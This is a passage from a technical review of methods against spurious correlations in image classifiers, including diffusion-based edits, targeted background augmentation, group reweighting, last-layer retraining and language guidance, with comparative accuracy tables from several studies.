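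3. A diffusion model edits the training images to fit these settings, and each image keeps its label.
4. Two filters remove failed edits.

The first filter uses CLIP to discard images that no longer show the general subject, such as a bird. The second uses a classifier trained on the original data. For each class c, the threshold t_c is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct label on training images of that class. ALIA discards an edit if the classifier's top class ŷ has a probability of at least t_ŷ. If ŷ is the original label, the edit probably changed too little. If ŷ is another class, the edit probably damaged the object.

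The second filter works poorly when the original classifier relies on the background. Such a classifier would confidently label a waterbird successfully edited onto land as a landbird, so the filter would discard the kind of image that the training set lacks.

ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9% on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new locations. No alternative exceeded 77.6%, not even adding about 2,000 real photographs from other new locations. But the written descriptions of settings came from empty photographs taken at the test locations, so ALIA had information about these places that a developer might lack.

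Dunlap and colleagues also used a version of Waterbirds with all exceptions removed from the training and validation sets, so group weights would have no exceptions to upweight. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy on this version by 7% over other augmentations, and that only adding real images gave better overall accuracy. But after correcting a bug in how they saved trained models, Dunlap and colleagues found that traditional augmentation beat ALIA at telling 200 bird species apart.

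Diffusion models can also add images to a particular underrepresented group. In an example from *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024), cats often appear with beds, and a classifier mistakes a dog on a bed for a cat. The method masks the part of an image that should stay unchanged, prompts the generator with the missing class, and adds the resulting pictures of dogs with beds to the training set.

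*ASPIRE*, also from 2024, needs neither group labels nor existing exceptions. A language model lists the foreground and background features mentioned in image descriptions. The method then edits the images to find which of these features are spuriously linked to the class, and a generator adapted to the edited images produces varied pictures without those features. Across four datasets, adding these pictures improved the worst-group accuracy of existing training methods by 1% to 38%. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the dataset and on how well the existing method works. The gains also suggest that generation and weighting can be combined, since the pictures supplement the existing methods.

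### Randomising only what is spurious

Breaking every link between an object and its setting can remove useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with wildlife cameras in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. The exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is not a general clue to which animals live there, but the habitat is, because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. Habitat is especially useful when an animal is blurred or partly hidden.

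They distinguish augmentations by what they randomise. Generic augmentations, such as flipping an image, change details unrelated to the camera. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that differs between cameras, including habitat. Targeted augmentations randomise only the spurious differences and keep the predictive ones.

For wildlife photographs, the targeted version pastes an animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species. This requires a mask for each animal and a record of which camera took each picture. For recordings of bird calls, it adds a call only to background sound from the same region. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over species and measured on new cameras or microphones:

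| Augmentation | Wildlife photographs | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Background from a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Choosing suitable backgrounds clearly helped, but pasting onto backgrounds chosen indiscriminately accounted for most of the gain in the photographs and more than half of it in the recordings.

Gao and colleagues also analysed a linear model with D training cameras and p features that vary between cameras. Compared with the best possible model, the expected additional error is

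no augmentation: at least K · (1 − D/p)

all differences randomised: K

where K depends on how much the predictive features matter. With targeted augmentation, the additional error falls roughly in proportion to log(D)/D once there are enough cameras. In their simulations, 5 of the features were predictive and 500 were spurious. With 200 cameras, the formulas then give at least 60% of K without augmentation and at most about 6% of K with targeted augmentation.

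In the analysis, randomising everything does worse than no augmentation, but this was not so in the experiments. The difference may arise because the analysis assumes unlimited images from each camera. In simulations with few images and few cameras, randomising everything helped.

The same principle explains why full stylisation can hurt performance, since it randomises texture even where texture is a core feature, as in classifying dog breeds or farmland. A more selective edit can avoid this. For tissue slides, Gao and colleagues varied only the colours of the two stains, which differ between hospitals, and left the cells' structure intact. Accuracy at a new hospital was 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best alternative.

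As with group weights, the right choice of backgrounds depends on whether the correlation will persist where the classifier is used. It does not persist in the Waterbirds test set, so pasting each training bird onto a background drawn at random from images of its own class would be a poor choice, because it would preserve the 95% correlation and leave the shortcut in place.

### Faulty edits and new shortcuts

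The strength of a text-guided edit is often a compromise between changing the image too little and changing it too much. Michaeli and Fried (2024) show an aircraft photograph that hardly changes at an edit strength of 0.5 and gains an extra engine at 0.75. They also show an image generated from text alone, in which the aircraft has a tail at both ends. Such errors matter most when classes differ in small details, because an added engine may turn one model of aircraft into another while the label stays the same.

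On Waterbirds, too, one of ALIA's two editing tools badly damaged or removed the bird in every example from a random sample. Weaker edits do not reliably solve this problem. On the wildlife photographs, they reduced ALIA's accuracy from 84.9% to 76.1%, probably because they left too much of the original setting.

Even a convincing edit can introduce a new shortcut if it leaves traces. Suppose a generator enlarges the two small Waterbirds groups to match the other group of the same class, adding 3,314 landbirds on water and 1,001 waterbirds on land. Every generated image would then pair a bird with the background that is unusual for its class. A network that could recognise generated images could predict the class from the background, reversing its prediction whenever the image was generated. It would correctly classify all but the 240 original images with mismatched backgrounds, or 97% of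 the new training set. On real photographs, it would be using the old background shortcut.

Editing images from the large groups in the same way, for example by giving landbirds new land backgrounds, removes this clue. Researchers can also remove known differences between real and generated images. Dunlap and colleagues cropped the top and bottom of every wildlife photograph because many of the originals had timestamps or watermarks there, which images generated from text usually lacked.

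## Which remedies carry over to other shifts

Papers that introduce a remedy usually test it on the shortcut it was designed for. Studies that compare many methods under one protocol are better evidence of how remedies perform under other shifts. In these studies, no family of remedies helps everywhere. The same method can also score very differently between studies, mostly because of differences in tuning and pretraining.

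### Small datasets and no pretraining

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared remedies under much harder conditions than Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random starting weights, mostly on 800 images. In the main version of each dataset, a spurious attribute matched the class in 98% of the images, so each minority group had eight training and two validation images.

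They gave group DRO and last-layer retraining the true group labels. They also tested a method that edits images, called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. An image generator changes each image slightly until the biased network changes its answer.
2. A teacher judges whether the class of the image really changed.
3. If it did not, the edit altered only the shortcut, and the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
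4. The network's last layer is fitted again on the enlarged set.

The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups:

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
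| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue, stain colour | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue, stain colour tied to one class only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

Editing did best in most of these tests, but unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of the editing method's developers. In one version of the tumour task, editing failed, lowering accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

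Delzer and Bender offer two explanations for why last-layer retraining did poorly on the squares. The more convincing one is that the balanced set consisted of 32 training images, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The follicle data allowed a balanced set of 372 images, and last-layer retraining gained 10 points there. Their own results count against the other explanation, that the last layer is the wrong place to correct such a simple cue, because the editing method also refits only the last layer and reached 94.5%.

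Group labels were also hard to infer. Delzer and Bender tried a technique that computes which parts of each image influenced the prediction and clusters the images by these patterns. It worked reliably only for the squares. In one inferred minority group of the watermark data, only 20% of the images had the right label. For gender, it produced no usable groups and sometimes sorted the faces by background colour instead.

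### Twelve methods with shared settings

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 methods on several datasets. One of these, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, because the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the methods. "Separate outputs" gives the network a different final classifier for each value of the spurious attribute. MAVias uses pretrained models to list image features that are irrelevant to the class, then discourages the network from relying on them.

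| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| Separate outputs | yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| MAVias | no | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |

A method's success on Waterbirds was a poor guide to its performance on the other datasets. Learning from Failure beat Just Train Twice by 3.5 points on Waterbirds but trailed it by 16 on CelebA and 26 on UrbanCars. MAVias did well on all three, though the same researchers developed both it and the benchmark.

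Weak regularisation is a likelier cause of group DRO's poor result on UrbanCars than the second shortcut, which Sarridis and colleagues blame. The second shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because group DRO also did badly on Waterbirds, which has only one. The networks for Waterbirds were trained for 100 epochs with the usual small L2 penalty, conditions under which group DRO loses much of its effect. Just Train Twice had a penalty 10,000 times as large. In the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, removing early stopping and strong penalties lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for group weights, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

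The comparison also has no baseline trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM). Five of the 12 methods scored above 94% on Waterbirds, so an ERM network with the same settings might have done well too.

To test a shift without known groups, Sarridis and colleagues used images from nine broad ImageNet classes with swapped backgrounds. Learning from Failure scored 94.3% on the original photographs and 81.5% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, a drop of 12.9 points. The drop was 11.6 points for Just Train Twice and 7.3 for MAVias. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, which look for images that a biased network gets wrong, therefore still depended considerably on the background, although some of each drop may come from the pasting itself.

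### Why gains depend on the baseline

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% in *Change is Hard*, 74.9% in those of Kirichenko and colleagues and 85.5% in those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. A remedy that reaches 88% could therefore claim a gain of 28 points or of 2.5. Three papers that report both ERM and group DRO show the effect:

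| Paper | ERM | Group DRO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 63.7% | 90.6% | 26.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.4% | 18.8 |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |

The group DRO results differ by only 4 points, while the ERM results differ by 22, so most of the disagreement about how much group DRO helps comes from differences in the ERM baseline.

Even within one study, ERM is sensitive to its settings. In the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, ERM's five best combinations of settings on Waterbirds ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while the five best for group subsampling ranged from 87.9% to 89.1%. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully and ERM casually can easily produce a gain of several points. Copying baselines from earlier papers brings the same risk, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) still copies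 them where published figures exist.

Model selection adds to the problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final model, including those designed to work without it. Delzer and Bender's experiments included a minority group with only two validation images, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On two datasets, group DRO did better with inferred group labels than with the true ones, which suggests that chance played a large part in the selection.

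Some studies report accuracy only on images that contradict the shortcut, which *BiasEdit* (2026) criticizes for leaving out performance on the other images. On Waterbirds, a classifier that called every bird on land a waterbird and every bird on water a landbird would get all the contradicting images right and all the others wrong, which worst-group accuracy would reveal.

Pretraining also favours some remedies over others. Most networks tested on Waterbirds have already learned from the bird photographs in ImageNet, which helps remedies such as last-layer retraining that rely on the network already having the core features. In a 2026 study of language guidance described below, a smaller network, apparently without such pretraining, correctly classified only 12.5% of the waterbirds on land.

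### Four kinds of subgroup shift

*Change is Hard* separates four ways in which the groups in training can differ from those in use:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with the class in training but not in use.
- **Attribute imbalance:** an attribute value is rare in training, for instance when few photographs of any class were taken at night.
- **Class imbalance:** a class is rare in training.
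- **Attribute generalisation:** an attribute value never occurs in training.

If c stands for the core features of an image and a for its other attributes, the probability of class y is

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the object itself, which should remain valid. The second is the evidence from the attributes, which a spurious correlation distorts. The third is the frequency of the class. Balancing the groups corrects the second and third factors as far as the training data allow. But if an attribute value never occurs in training, there are no data for estimating that value's part of the second factor, and the network has to ignore the attribute altogether.

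To find out where balancing helps, the researchers applied it separately to the features and to the final classifier. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points:

| Kind of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

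Balancing the classifier helped considerably against spurious correlations and rare classes but did nothing for rare or unseen attributes. So the claim that ERM already learns good enough features may hold for the background in Waterbirds, but rare attributes seem to require better features, and balancing the features helped only a little.

The full comparison of methods, without any group labels, followed the same pattern. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, where the validation images happen to have balanced backgrounds, but lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 74.4% on ImageNet photographs with new backgrounds. In one exception, a method that refits the classifier with class weights reached 33.1%, compared with 27.7% for ERM, on animal classes whose test images show subtypes absent from training. With so many methods in the comparison, one or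 two such gains are weak evidence that refitting helps with unseen attributes in general.

Across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy also went with lower precision on the worst class, meaning that more of the positive predictions were false alarms. Worst-group accuracy does not show this drop in precision. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. A classifier that finds 60 of them with 40 false alarms has a precision of 60%. One that finds 90 with 510 false alarms has a precision of 15%. The second does better on the sick patients, but a hospital might still prefer the first.

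### What augmentation and pretraining add to weighting

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to test 19 methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets show simple objects, and the other two contain tissue slides and wildlife photographs. In a task of recognising coloured shapes, a spurious correlation would mean that most ellipses were blue and most hearts were red. In what they call low-data drift, red shapes of every kind would be rare, and in an unseen data shift there would be none.

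Their baseline networks already sampled rare combinations more often. The comparison therefore measures roughly what other remedies add to weighting. One of these was learned augmentation, in which an image generator changes an attribute and leaves the rest of the image alone, for example by turning a blue ellipse red. Training then draws on a mixture of two distributions:

p_aug = (1 − α) · p_reweighted + α · p_generated

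where α is the share of generated images.

Learned augmentation was the most consistent remedy for spurious correlations, though ordinary ImageNet augmentation and ImageNet pretraining also helped consistently. For low-data drift, pretraining was the most consistent, and both kinds of augmentation brought smaller gains. One possible explanation is that a generator can supply missing combinations of shape and colour if it has enough examples of each colour. In low-data drift, one colour, such as red, is rare across all shapes, so the generator has little to learn from. Like group weights, learned augmentation requires attribute labels.

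The best method still varied between datasets, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose one in advance. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) found that ERM with augmentation is a strong baseline if the pretrained model suits the task, and that group DRO is competitive against spurious correlations.

These results are more encouraging than those in *Change is Hard*, partly because Wiles and colleagues count pretraining as a remedy. *Change is Hard* uses ImageNet pretraining by default for image models, so ERM's score already includes its benefit.

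### Larger pretraining sets

*Change is Hard* found that replacing the usual ImageNet pretraining with a larger version of ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy, and that a still larger and more varied collection raised it further. The gains were consistent and significant. Pretraining with labels also beat pretraining without them in most experiments.

More data does not always change which cue a network prefers. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the shape bias of a ResNet-50 stayed the same with more data. But larger pretraining requires no knowledge of the shortcut, so it is the most widely applicable alternative to reweighting, augmentation and style transfer. It can also complement them, because it does not remove correlations from the data engineers later use to fine-tune the network.

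*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares several remedies on a large CLIP vision transformer whose parameters stay fixed, using Waterbirds and UrbanCars among other datasets. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with those of a written prompt for each class, or engineers can fit a linear classifier to the image features. One of the remedies changes only the prompt features and leaves the shortcut in the image features. It can therefore alter predictions made with prompts, but not those made by the linear classifier.

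Much other work still relies on older networks. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019. Results for a ResNet-50 are weak evidence about the far larger multimodal models now in use, which were trained on much more varied images. How much these models would gain from reweighting or stylisation remains largely untested.

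### Guidance from a language model

An ordinary label identifies an image's class but not how similar that class is to others. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of adding this information from a frozen language model, neither of which requires captions for individual images.

In explicit guidance, the language model turns a description of each class into a vector. For a batch of N images, the method computes a matrix S_image of the similarities between the images' features and a matrix S_text of the similarities between their class descriptions. Training then minimises

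classification loss + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_image − S_text‖²

If the descriptions of a cat and a dog are similar, the network learns similar features for pictures of them. Implicit guidance instead passes the image features through a fixed block of the language model before the classifier, and leaves the loss function unchanged.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
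| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Artistic renditions | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with misleading colour tints | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Both versions helped with renditions and shifted decisions on cue-conflict images from texture towards shape. Networks trained with either version also lost less accuracy than ordinarily trained ones as AdaIN stylisation became stronger. The gain on renditions may only mean that the networks became better classifiers in general, because explicit guidance also raised ordinary accuracy by 7 points on TinyImageNet, the dataset they were trained on.

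The results against shortcuts were mixed. The largest gains came on a version of CelebA in which most of the women in the training set were blonde and most of the men were not. Implicit guidance raised overall accuracy there from 61.3% to 75.9%, and accuracy on non-blonde women from 27.7% to 53.8%. It raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by more than half in relative terms, but the network still got four out of five wrong. Accuracy on the tinted images, where each class had its own colour in training, stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. Implicit guidance lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.9 points. It uses extra layers and a different training algorithm, so its gains may not all come from language.

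### The families side by side

The table below combines these comparisons with the results for individual remedies. The last column gives the change in accuracy on ordinary test images. These figures come from different studies with different baselines, so they show only the rough size of each effect and cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Family | What must be known beforehand | Where it has helped | Where it has not helped reliably | Change in clean accuracy |
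|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights, subsampling, group DRO | The group of every training image | New proportions of known groups | Groups or attributes absent from training | Up to about 3 points lower |
| Extra weight for a first network's errors | Usually the groups in a validation set | Easy shortcuts that have some exceptions | Wrong labels, shortcuts without exceptions | 4 to 8 points lower for Just Train Twice |
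| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a small held-out set | Spurious correlations, rare classes | Rare or unseen attributes, most of the gain on corruptions | About 4 points lower |
| Pasted, edited or generated images | Usually which cue to change, and often where the object is | Shortcuts with few or no exceptions, new camera locations | Cues that the edits leave intact | 2 points lower with recombined ImageNet images |
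| Style transfer | That texture and colour are not needed for the task | Noise, weather, drawings | Reliance on backgrounds, some kinds of blur | 1.5 points lower with photographs added, 16 lower without |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | Which changes leave the class intact | Sketches | Fully repainted images | From 0.3 points higher to 5.5 lower |
| Larger pretraining sets | Nothing about the shortcut | Worst groups on several datasets | Shape bias, which can stay the same | Usually higher |
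| Language guidance | Class descriptions, for the explicit version | Renditions, stylised images, hair colour tied to gender, to a small extent Waterbirds | A colour that identifies the class in training | Explicit up to 9 points higher, implicit up to 3 lower |
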